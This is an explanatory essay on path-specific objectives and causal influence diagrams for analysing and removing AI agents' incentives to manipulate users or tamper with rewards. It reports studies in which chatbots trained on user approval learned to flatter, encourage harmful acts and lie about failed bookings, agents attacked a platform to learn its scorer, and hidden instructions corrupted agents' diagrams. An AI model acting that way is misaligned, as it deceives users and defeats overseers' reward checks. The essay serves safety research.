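# Path-specific objectives: training agents to ignore harmful routes to reward

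## What a causal model says about an agent's choice

A path-specific objective trains an agent by counting only the effects of an action that reach the agent's reward through routes its designers permit. Designers need one when the agent could also earn reward through a route they would forbid. For example, a system that recommends articles and gets a point for each click can earn more points by learning what a reader likes, or by changing the reader so that their clicks are easier to predict. A reinforcement-learning agent (one that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward) might also raise its score by altering the mechanism that computes the reward. Ordinary training treats all these gains alike because each one increases the reward.

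Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training the agent so that it gains nothing by changing users' preferences. They point out that designing a better reward instead would require someone to specify which preferences users ought to have, and few people would want that job. Their approach requires a way to distinguish how much of an action's effect passes through the user's preferences from how much does not, and causal models provide one.

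Researchers only partly know how far real recommenders fit this description. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter with 806 users, comparing the top ten tweets in its engagement-based ranking with the ten latest from accounts each user followed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24). They left readers feeling worse about those opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a seven-week randomised experiment on the same platform, since renamed X, which 4,965 people completed. Switching from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement and moved answers on policy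 and current news in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. It did not detectably change partisanship or hostility between the parties, and switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

So a ranking can change feelings and some opinions. There is also evidence that opinions matter for engagement. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found in experiments that people with more extreme views engaged more actively, and that a personalised ranking that rewarded engagement raised clicks toward extreme content by about 20%. But none of this evidence measures how many clicks a ranking gained by changing people's opinions, which is the quantity a designer would want to exclude from the objective.

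### A recommender with two articles

In an invented example, a recommender has one slot and can show either a balanced article or an inflammatory one. The balanced article gets 0.5 expected clicks, meaning that half of the readers who see it click. The inflammatory article is a little less interesting on its merits and gets 0.4 directly. It also agitates readers, which makes them more likely to click and adds another 0.3.

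An agent that maximises expected clicks shows the inflaming article because it scores 0.7, against 0.5 for the balanced article. The agent doesn't need a theory of human emotion to do this, and a learner that only counts clicks per article ends up making the same choice with no variable for mood in its code. Yet the inflaming article leads only because of its effect on mood. Without the 0.3 that this effect adds, it would score 0.4 and the agent would show the balanced article.

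The diagram has three nodes, with "article" on the left, "clicks" on the right and "mood" above and between them. One arrow runs directly from article to clicks. A second route runs from article to mood, then from mood to clicks.

### Equations and interventions

A structural causal model adds equations to such a picture, giving each variable's value from its direct causes and a random background term. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) lists four components: the background variables, the variables of interest, one function for each variable of interest, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Its example closely resembles the recommender, with political and apolitical posts. The paper assumes that the background variables are independent of one another and that no variable causes itself, even indirectly. All the randomness in the model comes from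 the background variables, so once their values are fixed, the equations determine everything else.

In the recommender example, the equation for mood sets the reader's mood to agitated after the inflaming article and calm after the balanced one. The equation for clicks has a background term *e*, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The reader clicks when *e* is below a threshold that depends on the article and the mood.

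| Article | Reader calm | Reader agitated |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Inflaming | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Only two of these cells, 0.5 and 0.7, occur when the system runs normally. The 0.4 comes from the set-up of the example. Getting the 0.8 also requires assuming that agitation adds 0.3 whichever article is on the screen.

An intervention, usually written do(X = x), sets a variable X to a chosen value x. It replaces the variable's equation with that constant and leaves all the other equations unchanged. For instance, setting mood to calm and showing the inflaming article gives 0.4.

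Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: a brief introduction*, use a lawn sprinkler to show how intervening differs from observing. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass is certain to turn green if it is on and has a 30% chance of doing so if it is off. A neighbour who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30% to about 59%. If the neighbour paints the grass green instead, the probability stays at 30%, because painting the grass reveals nothing about the sprinkler. A table of how often the two things occur together cannot yield both answers, because the same table fits a world in which the grass affects the sprinkler, so the direction of causation has to be established from something other than the table.

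### What would have happened otherwise

A counterfactual question is about a particular case in which something has already happened. Suppose the recommender showed a reader the inflaming article and she clicked on it. Would she have clicked if it had shown her the balanced one instead?

Computing the answer takes three steps. Her click shows that her *e* was below 0.7, so the first step is to discard all higher values. The second is to replace the inflaming article with the balanced one. The third is to run the equations again with the remaining values of *e*. A click on the balanced article requires *e* below 0.5, which covers five sevenths of the remaining range, so the probability that she would have clicked on it is about 0.71. This is higher than the 0.5 for readers in general because her click is evidence that she clicks easily.

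The figure of 0.71 is somewhat suspect because it assumes that the same *e* governs her response to both articles. If each article had its own independent draw, the counterfactual would drop to 0.5, but every click rate that an experiment could measure would stay the same, so we can't tell from click logs which version is right. Anyone who judges a single case afterwards relies on an assumption of this kind, even if they haven't stated it.

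A nested counterfactual is the value a variable would take if one of its causes were set to the value that cause would have had under a different action. The useful one here is the expected number of clicks if the reader were shown the inflaming article but were in the mood she would have been in after the balanced article. The balanced article would have left her calm, so the expected number of clicks is 0.4. If she were instead shown the balanced article but were in the mood the inflaming one produces, it would be 0.8.

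These two numbers split the inflaming article's advantage into two effects. Compared with the balanced article, which earns 0.5, the inflaming article loses 0.1 through the direct route and gains 0.3 through the route through mood, which gives the observed lead of 0.2. A path-specific objective that forbids the route through mood would score the inflaming article at 0.4 and so prefer the balanced one. The two effects add up to the full lead because agitation adds the same amount to both articles' scores, but they might not if the effect of agitation depended on the article.

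The construction comes from medicine as much as from computing. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considers a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may alter how well the drug works. To isolate the effect that passes through the aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as that patient *would have taken* under treatment. Fixing one dose for everybody answers a different question. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. The drug does nothing for her if her aspirin stays at its untreated level of zero, but it works if her aspirin is fixed at some positive dose.

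The same difference can arise in the recommender example. "Set the mood to calm" and "set the mood to what it would have been after the balanced article" are equivalent only because every reader in the example is calm after the balanced article. They differ for a reader who arrives furious and stays furious whatever she reads. The second, nested version gives the recommender no credit for her anger but still lets it respond to the fact that she is angry. It is also harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without the treatment.

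### Adding an agent to the picture

In a structural causal model, every variable already has an equation, so none is left for an agent to choose. A causal influence diagram can represent choices. It is a causal graph in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are the utility it maximises. By convention, rectangles mark decisions, diamonds or octagons mark utilities, and circles or rounded boxes mark all other nodes, which are called "chance" nodes. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses, and most authors draw it dotted or dashed.

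*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat, with the person's fitness as its utility. The right intake depends on physical activity, which the program cannot observe, so it uses a step count from a fitness tracker. In the diagram, arrows lead from physical activity to the step count and to fitness, and a dotted arrow leads from the step count to the decision. No dotted arrow leads from physical activity to the decision, which shows that the program has to rely on a proxy.

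The decision node has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what it knows. The policy supplies the equation, which makes the model an ordinary structural causal model where interventions and counterfactuals work as before. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utility nodes.

In the recommender's diagram, "article" is in a rectangle, "mood" in a rounded box and "clicks" in a diamond. The diagram has no dotted arrow because this recommender has no information about its reader. Everitt and colleagues draw a fuller version that adds the reader's original opinions and the system's model of them, so the choice of posts can depend on who is reading.

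The diagram shows that the article affects clicks through the reader's mood, but not by how much. It would look the same if this route were worth 0.003 clicks instead of 0.3. For some purposes that is a strength, because designers often know what affects what long before they know the size of the effect. From the route alone, they can tell that an optimal agent could have reason to influence the reader's mood to get clicks, which the literature calls an instrumental control incentive.

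Choosing the nodes of a causal model is a difficulty that comes before using it. In the discussion under *Causality: a brief introduction*, one commenter objected that something has to decide how to divide the world into variables, and that an AI system might divide it differently from its designers. The reply accepted that causal claims are relative to a choice of variables, and added that there must be a well-defined way to measure and set each variable. Clicks easily meet this requirement, but mood meets it much less well, as do opinion and preference, which designers most want to protect.

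### Where the ideas came from

Howard, Matheson and colleagues, in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2006), recall that analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973, because a conventional decision tree could not handle the number of scenarios they faced. They were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and valuing information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. In 2001 Pearl defined the effect that an action transmits along any chosen set of paths. In 2016 Chris Olah suggested an agent that maximises a quantity while ignoring its influence through some channel, and Taylor formalised the idea in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016). One of Taylor's examples is an AI that maximises its reward signal but disregards any effect it has through the source code that computes the signal, and so has no reason to rewrite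 the code. From 2019 onward the researchers who make up the Causal Incentives Working Group, several of them at DeepMind and Oxford, combined these ideas. They first used the diagrams to analyse an agent's incentives, then developed the path-specific objective in 2022. More recently, *MONA* (2025) uses the diagrams to analyse a training method, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

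### Before training and after the event

A designer can use a causal model to answer two different questions. The first is which routes the objective rewards. The designer can answer this from the diagram and the objective before training an agent, and the answer covers every action the agent might come to take. In the case of the click-maximising recommender, the objective rewards clicks that come from agitation as readily as clicks that come from interest.

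The other question, "did this action cause that harm?", can only be asked after both have occurred. Suppose a reader saw the inflaming article on Tuesday and sent a stranger an abusive message an hour later. Whether the article caused the message depends on facts about that reader on that day, such as whether she was already in a rage when she opened the page. Philosophers and computer scientists call this relation actual causation and have formal tests for it. For example, *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) discusses a test by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and examines which of several agents was the cause of there being no collision.

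A recommender can have a reason to agitate people without agitating a particular reader, and the reverse is also possible. The click-maximiser has a standing reason to agitate people, but the person who saw its article on Tuesday may already have been as angry as they could be, so the article didn't change their mood. Suppose instead that a different inflaming article earns 0.6 clicks on its merits alone. A recommender whose objective gives no credit for mood will still choose it over the balanced article, which earns 0.5, and the reader will still end up agitated.

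## Drawing the diagram and finding what the agent has reason to control

A designer who wants to know whether an agent has reason to agitate its readers, or to change anything else, begins by drawing a causal influence diagram of the agent's situation. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the agent's decisions and what the agent knows when it makes each one.
2. List the utilities, meaning the quantities that training rewards. For the recommender this is clicks, even if the company would rather have satisfied readers.
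3. Add the variables that lie between the decisions and the utilities, along with any outside factors that affect them.
4. Draw an arrow from one variable to another wherever changing the first, with every other variable in the diagram held fixed, would change the second. Draw dotted arrows into each decision from what the agent knows.
5. Follow the arrows forward from a decision and mark every variable they reach. Then work backward from the utility and mark every variable that leads to it. A variable with both marks lies on a directed path from decision to utility, and the agent may have reason to control it.

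Everitt and colleagues analyse their fuller recommender this way in *Agent Incentives*. The reader's original opinions and the system's model of them come before the choice of posts, so no arrow leads from the decision to either. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the reader's later opinions. Only the later opinions and the clicks get both marks. The system would do better with some readers than with others, but it cannot change the opinions they arrived with.

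The marks on clicks are harmless because getting clicks is the recommender's job. Whether the marks on opinions are a problem depends on whom you ask, and the diagram can't settle it. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique of this line of work, observes that an amoral social media company might be content for its algorithm to change opinions, while the users would object strongly.

### The instrumental control incentive

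A directed path shows only that the decision could affect utility through some variable. The formal definition requires that it does so when the agent is already acting optimally.

Let *c* be what the agent knows when it decides, and let X(d) be the value that a variable X would take if the agent chose action *d*. Let U(X(d)) be the utility if X took that value while the action actually chosen determined everything else. This is a nested counterfactual. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X in context *c* if, for every optimal policy, there is some action *d* for which

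E[U(X(d)) | c] ≠ E[U | c].

In the two-article example, the optimal policy shows the inflaming article. If *d* is the balanced article, the left side is 0.4 clicks, the nested counterfactual worked out earlier, and the right side is 0.7. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on mood. Pearl calls this kind of effect, which passes from the decision to the utility through one chosen variable, a natural indirect effect.

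Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They treat the agent's decision as two copies, one that acts on the world only through X and another that acts in every other way. If changing the copy that works through X would change the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. For the recommender, one copy sets the reader's mood and the other puts an article on the screen. Switching the mood copy from inflaming to balanced reduces clicks by 0.3.

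Whether the recommender has an incentive to control mood also depends on the reader. Suppose it can see that a reader has arrived furious and will stay furious whatever she reads. It shows her the balanced article, which gets 0.8 clicks from an agitated reader. The inflaming article would have left her in the same mood, so the substitution doesn't change the clicks, and the recommender has no incentive to control her mood, though it still has one with calm readers.

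The definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ, not that the agent exploit the difference. If agitation added 0.05 clicks instead of 0.3, the inflaming article would get 0.45 and the recommender would show the balanced one for 0.5. The balanced article would still get 0.55 from a reader in the mood that the inflaming one produces, so the incentive remains even though the recommender leaves its readers calm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, as Everitt and colleagues report, ask instead whether the agent would act differently if its decision had no influence on the variable. By that test, mood matters when agitation adds 0.3, because the recommender would switch articles, but not when it adds 0.05. A designer who finds an instrumental control incentive still has to ask whether it is large enough to change what the agent does.

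### What a path proves

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

Suppose first that there is no such path. Then either no path leads from the decision to X, or no path leads from X to any utility. In the first case, X has the same value whatever the agent does, so replacing X with X(d) changes nothing. In the second case, the replacement may change X, but this doesn't affect any utility. Either way, the two expected utilities are equal, whatever equations and probabilities the designer attaches to the diagram.

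If there is a path, the proof constructs a model that fits the diagram and in which the agent has the incentive. The decision can be 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. The utility at the end therefore equals the decision, and the only optimal choice is 1. Setting X to the value it would have had under the choice 0 makes every later variable on the path 0 and reduces the utility from 1 to 0, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

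If there is no path, the designer can rule out the incentive without measuring anything, but a path shows only that some model with those arrows has the incentive, and the designer's model may not. Suppose agitation makes half of all readers 0.3 more likely to click and the other half 0.3 less likely, and the recommender can't tell them apart. Both arrows on the path through mood are real, but the effects cancel on average. The balanced article gets 0.5 whether readers are calm or agitated, so the recommender has no incentive to control their mood. Finding this out takes data about readers, which the graph doesn't contain.

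Even if the graph rules out an incentive to control X, the agent's best action might still change X as a side effect, in which case the agent has an impact incentive.

### Why the intervention incentive gave way

The first version of this theory used a simpler test, based on whether the agent would benefit if it could set X however it liked. Decision analysts call the gain the value of control. In the recommender example, an agent with direct control over mood would agitate every reader and show the balanced article, getting 0.8 clicks instead of 0.7, so the value of control over mood is 0.1. Everitt and colleagues (2019) said that an agent had an "intervention incentive" on any variable for which this value was positive.

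An agent can benefit from controlling many things that it has no means of controlling. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) gave the example of a chess program, which would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation because it would gain from one. This incentive doesn't help anyone predict the program's moves if the program cannot make its opponent resign. Carey and colleagues therefore also required that the decision be able to influence the variable, and called the result a control incentive. The later name, instrumental control incentive, makes it clearer that the concept covers means to utility and excludes side effects.

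The graphical test for value of control starts at the variable X instead of at the decision. After the designer deletes the dotted arrows from useless observations, X can have positive value of control if a directed path leads from it to a utility. In the fuller recommender, every variable other than the decision passes this test, including the reader's original opinions. A designer who tried to protect every variable that passes would spend effort on some that the system can't influence. The test is more useful for identifying what an agent would want to influence if it gained new abilities.

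In a particular model, an agent can also have an instrumental control incentive on a variable without valuing further control of it. In the proof's copying model, for example, the agent already sets X to 1 through its decision, so it would gain nothing from controlling X directly. But it would lose all its reward if it could no longer influence X.

### What the agent responds to

Response incentives concern influence in the opposite direction, from the world to the decision. An agent has a response incentive on X if every optimal policy would choose differently after some change to X. Designers want some of these incentives, since an agent ought to respond to its shutdown button, for example.

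To find response incentives, the designer again starts by deleting the dotted arrows from useless observations. An observation is useless if, given the decision and everything else the agent sees, it provides no further information about any utility the agent can affect. In the calorie example, Everitt and colleagues add an estimate of walking distance that depends only on the step count. Since the program already sees the step count, the estimate adds nothing. A response incentive on X is possible if a directed path still leads from X to the decision after the deletions.

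The test matters most for fairness. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues consider a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. They assume that race affects which school an applicant attended, that the school affects grades, and that gender affects neither. An optimal predictor ignores gender but responds to race through the school, even though race is not one of its inputs. Removing the school from the inputs removes this response incentive. But without the school, knowing an applicant's race would help the predictor, so it would use race if another input revealed it.

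An example from Carey and colleagues shows how the three concepts differ. A lecturer is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants her students to do well on a test. She knows how many graduate students are in the class and has read the reviews of her latest paper, but she can't know who will be ill.

| Variable | Value of control possible | Instrumental control incentive possible | Response incentive possible |
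|---|---|---|---|
| Class attendance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Student illness | Yes | No | No |
| Number of graduate students | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reviews of her paper | No | No | No |

Attendance is the most important of these four variables for someone designing a path-specific objective, because it is the only one the lecturer could use to improve results.

### Missing variables and missing arrows

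Every conclusion so far depends on having the right diagram. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this analysis descriptive because it starts from a given causal graph and works out what the agent has an incentive to do. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an engineer who supplies the graph by examining the variables one at a time and adding each as a node. The learning agent normally has no access to the full structural causal model and relies on the assumptions in the engineer's diagram.

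If the designer leaves mood out of the recommender's diagram, only a single arrow from article to clicks remains. That diagram is correct, since the article does affect clicks, but no one can learn anything about mood from it. The procedure won't prompt the designer to add mood, because a model without it predicts clicks just as well. The list in the third step therefore has to include anything people would mind the agent changing, as well as anything that helps explain the reward.

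A missing arrow is worse because it leads to a wrong answer. Suppose the designer draws mood and the arrow from article to mood, but leaves out the arrow from mood to clicks. There is now no path to clicks through mood, so the criterion rules out an incentive that exists. The designer can't detect the mistake from click logs, because the article completely determines the reader's mood in this example. A function of the article alone, 0.5 for balanced and 0.7 for inflaming, matches the click data exactly. Even randomising which article each reader sees would not help. The designer would have to change mood by some other means, perhaps by showing some readers something calming between the article and the chance to click.

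Everitt and colleagues illustrate the general point with two diagrams that give the same joint probabilities for all the variables under every policy, but only one has an arrow from X to utility. Both meet older definitions of a causal influence diagram. Only the one with the arrow shows the incentives correctly, so a designer can't safely reuse a diagram drawn to the older, looser definitions.

They argue that the difficulty partly resolves itself, because many causal relationships follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. This is convincing for the parts engineers wrote, since a team knows which log its reward code reads and therefore which variables feed directly into the reward. It is much less convincing for the route through a reader's mind, which nobody on the team designed. Causal diagrams are also poor at representing relationships that change over time, so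 a diagram that was accurate at launch could be missing an arrow a year later.

### More than one decision

The criterion covers a single decision, but most agents make many. In *incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to extend it to several decisions. The designer can treat every decision but one as following a fixed policy, but this fails when the other policies would adapt. The designer can also treat the agent's whole policy as one large decision made at the start. This works only when there is a single agent, and it doesn't show which of the smaller decisions an incentive belongs to.

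They illustrate the failure with actor-critic, a common arrangement in reinforcement learning in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, while the critic's utility depends on how well its scores predict the real reward. The actor's action changes the state of the world, which changes the reward, but no path leads from the state to the actor's own utility. The actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the state by the single-decision criterion. Yet the critic learns to give high scores to actions that lead to rewarding states, so the actor behaves just as if it were trying to control the state. The criterion is reliable only when nothing else in the system adapts to the change the designer is imagining. A designer who separates the agent from the reward by placing a learned predictor between them should check whether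 the predictor keeps learning from the results.

Long sequences of decisions also produce large diagrams. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) shows how to build a model of one agent from smaller models that share certain variables, called a bridge. In its simplest example, a consumer lives for two periods, and first-period savings are the bridge. Anyone who knows the savings can work out the best second-period plan without knowing how the consumer arrived at them.

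This separation is possible when the bridge variables carry no further information about later utility, given the later decisions and what the agent knows when making them. It can greatly reduce computation. With 100 possible policies in each of two periods and 5 possible levels of savings, a search over every combination of policies examines 10,000 cases. Solving the second period for each level of savings, and then solving the first period, takes about 600.

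The next example adds habit. Consuming more in the first period raises the standard against which the consumer judges the second, so the same consumption gives less satisfaction. First-period consumption now affects later utility through both savings and habit, and the modeller has to add habit to the bridge or the separation fails. A recommender that changes its readers' tastes has much the same structure, because this week's article affects next week's clicks through both what the system has learned and what the reader has come to like.

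Benthall and Lujan aim to solve models quickly, but the bridge also helps designers find incentives. Every path from an early decision to a later utility has to cross it, so a designer should look among the bridge's variables for things the agent might change now to benefit later. *MONA* applies diagrams to a related case, an agent trained one step at a time.

### Diagrams that language models draw

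Drawing diagrams by hand is slow, and an assistant that operates someone's phone faces a new situation with every request. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language models draw their own diagrams. Before acting, the model builds a diagram of its task by calling functions that add nodes and arrows, and it labels each utility as relating to helpfulness or safety. Another function checks for cycles and disconnected parts. The program then adds a text version of the diagram to the model's prompt, and the model can revise the diagram after each step.

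Letting agents revise their diagrams made a large difference on phone tasks, where the danger often appears only partway through. In one task, the user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the messages turn out to be about planning a theft. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agents refused 80% of high-risk phone tasks when they could revise their diagrams and 37% when they had to keep their first one. Revision made almost no difference on 4,050 tests involving harmful code, where the danger is usually visible from the start. GPT-4o refused 47% of those tests with the diagram, compared with 31% when the prompt simply told it to put safety first.

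With these gains, each action cost about three times as much, and agents completed fewer harmless phone tasks in some cases because they stopped to ask permission before reading messages. The experiments also don't show how much of the improvement comes from causal structure. An equally detailed list of possible harms, without any arrows, might have worked as well, but the competing prompts only asked for safety considerations or warned about risky commands.

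The checking function can confirm that a diagram is well formed but not that it is true. Hahm and colleagues tested ten tasks in which the agent came across hidden malicious instructions, for example in a social media post. GPT-4o resisted the instructions in seven tasks with the diagram and in one without it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B resisted them in three either way. Qwen2.5-72B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes added incorrect nodes in response to the malicious text, so the attacker had in effect edited the diagram meant to protect the user. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may draw better diagrams, but an agent that draws its own diagram can still make the same mistakes about the world in the diagram as in its actions.

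The model uses its diagram to predict the results of an action, whereas a designer draws one to find out what the training objective rewards.

### When the agent learns a different goal

A designer's analysis assumes that the trained agent maximises the utility in the diagram. Training may instead produce an agent with a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that this can happen to systems trained to answer honestly.

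In one of its examples, developers train an agent to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer grades the answers. The grades depend only on what the engineer can see. If a fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice, the diagram has no arrow from the code's true correctness to the grade. An agent could do well in training by reporting what it believes about the code, or by predicting what the engineer will say.

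If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that remains optimal under all changes of circumstance will predict the engineer. Even if the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make them on some harder code later, training that selects agents only for capability may still produce one that predicts the engineer, because such an agent also earns full marks. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internal workings instead of relying on its answers.

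The paper proves a more general result for any training environment in which two different goals lead to the same best behaviour. The result could apply to a recommender. If none of the articles available in training got extra clicks by agitating readers, an agent that maximises clicks and an agent that ignores clicks gained by changing readers' moods would make the same choices. Their choices would differ once an article appeared that could get more clicks by making people angry.

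## Deciding which routes to forbid

A diagram can show that a recommender has an incentive to control both its readers' clicks and their mood, but not which of the two it should leave alone. Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to decide based on delicate states, which are parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are a likely example, since few designers would want to write down the correct ones, and people who try to distort someone's beliefs often succeed.

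A state is delicate only if it is both hard to specify and easy to damage. Bandwidth is easy to specify, because a company knows what it costs to stream a video and can charge the agent for it. If a state is hard to specify but also hard to damage, an agent with a reason to control it will do little harm. Leaving a delicate state out of the reward doesn't protect it, since the click-maximising recommender still has a reason to agitate readers.

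Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a state can be hard to specify. The example of vagueness below is invented, and the other examples are based on theirs.

| Reason | What stops designers from rewarding the right state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | No ethical order of better and worse exists, or writing one down would itself be wrong | A user's political views |
| Vague | An order exists, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it | How upset a reader should be by news of a disaster |
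| Unenforceable | The agent could disable the penalty | The code that computes the reward |
| Illegal | The law forbids the reward | The market price of an asset |
| Structural | The designers have divided up roles on purpose | A performance measure that a second agent relies on |

Some of these reasons may not last. As researchers get better at learning rewards from human judgments, fewer states will be too vague to specify, and designers may prefer to reward good outcomes directly. Better methods won't change the market price case, because a designer could already write that reward and the law would still forbid it.

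### Stability

Removing an agent's incentive to influence a delicate state protects that state only if the agent is unlikely to harm it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call this property "stability" and compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily with the right pressure in the right places, but which someone can fumble with, or even use as a mallet, without opening. Similarly, making users type out a command before they delete their files prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop an intruder who wants the files gone.

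Stability is a matter of degree, because some behaviour can always harm a manipulable state, and an agent might happen to behave that way while pursuing something else. One bad example can show that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already live among influences that pull in many directions. That is more plausible for a single article than for a feed that someone reads every day. They describe a possible failure in which the content that most interests a person, given their current views, also radicalises them. The agent would then radicalise people even though it had no reason to. In their simulated recommender, users' preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random.

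### A user's preferences

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already given safety training, and in most of the experiments the same model also played the users. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbots were encouraging therapy clients to take drugs or steal if the clients wanted to hear that. They also endorsed extreme political views and told customers their tickets were booked when the booking tool had failed.

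In another experiment, only 2% of the therapy clients would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these clients from their background information and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

Most of this behaviour didn't require changing what users wanted. The therapy clients already wanted encouragement, and the political users already held their views. The reward came from the user's approval of the reply, so an objective that forbids only the route through changed preferences would still reward the flattery. The closest case to changing preferences involved users undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking. The chatbot left out the drawbacks, and more of these users went ahead. Those who did gave higher ratings later in the conversation, because the simulation assumed they would enjoy it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge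 that this set-up is unrealistic.

OpenAI reported that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have helped make the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that users of another chatbot often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so a model that predicted these ratings favoured flattery. The chatbot's developers stopped using such predictions as a direct training target and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

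There is better evidence that preferences can be manipulated. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested a model explicitly instructed to manipulate people. The model made people more likely to reverse their position on public policy, financial risk and health. The effect was largest for financial risk and smallest for health, where the model had no clear effect on how many people came to hold their existing preference more strongly. Because the model was told to manipulate, these results don't show that training for approval or clicks would teach a model to do the same. The only evidence here for that comes from simulated users.

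### The reward mechanism

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test seemed motivated mainly by learning how the test's scorer worked.

The code that computes a reward is a strong candidate for protection. A penalty for tampering can't be enforced if the agent can delete the penalty. The code is also probably stable, since agents seldom rewrite a scoring program by accident. And there is little moral disagreement about protecting it, because hardly anyone wants an agent to succeed by editing its own score.

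It is harder to say where the scoring mechanism ends. An agent could get an unearned score by editing the scoring program, altering the records the program reads, or submitting work that exploits a bug in the program. If the designer protects only the program, the agent can still gain by altering the records. If the designer protects the records too, the agent can still exploit the bug, because it does so through the ordinary route from its work to its score. Closing that route would leave the agent no way to earn a score, so the designer has to fix the bug instead.

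When the reward is a user's rating, the user's mind is part of the reward mechanism. A designer who wants to protect the mechanism must therefore decide which ways of pleasing the user are legitimate.

### A person's false belief

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, trained agents with a deceptive route removed. They used a definition from earlier work by Ward and others, under which one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. An agent counts as believing a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false.

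Their first game has a signaller, which is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and an opponent that wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller chooses to defend or retreat, and the opponent sees this choice but not the signaller's strength. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The opponent's best policy is to attack only when the signaller retreats. A weak signaller therefore gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, because defending makes it look strong and the opponent doesn't attack.

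Under ordinary training, the signaller learned to bluff. Sahbane and colleagues removed the arrow from the signaller's choice to the opponent's choice during training. The signaller could no longer gain by influencing the opponent, so it learned to retreat when it was weak.

In the second game, the signaller knows a number that the opponent has to bet on, and it scores only through the opponent's bet. It usually scores when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it can score more if the opponent makes a particular wrong bet. Removing the arrow took away the signaller's reasons both to lie and to tell the truth, so it learned nothing. A different method, which checked policies during training and rejected deceptive ones, produced an honest signaller that still scored well. Both games are simple enough for a person to work out the best strategies by hand, so they show how removing a route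 can fail but not how often it would fail in practice.

The cause of the failure would also be present in larger systems. True and false messages both affect a person's beliefs through the same arrow in the causal diagram, so an objective that gives an agent no credit for influencing someone's beliefs also gives it no credit for teaching them. A designer could split the belief into a true part and a false part and forbid only the route through the false part. But someone would then have to know which messages were true, which is hard for many of the claims that chatbots make.

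If the forbidden route is defined too narrowly, the agent can find another harmful one. Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk customers out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Even with the filter, the reward still favoured anything that kept customers from learning that the booking tool had failed.

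### Using, affecting and keeping constant

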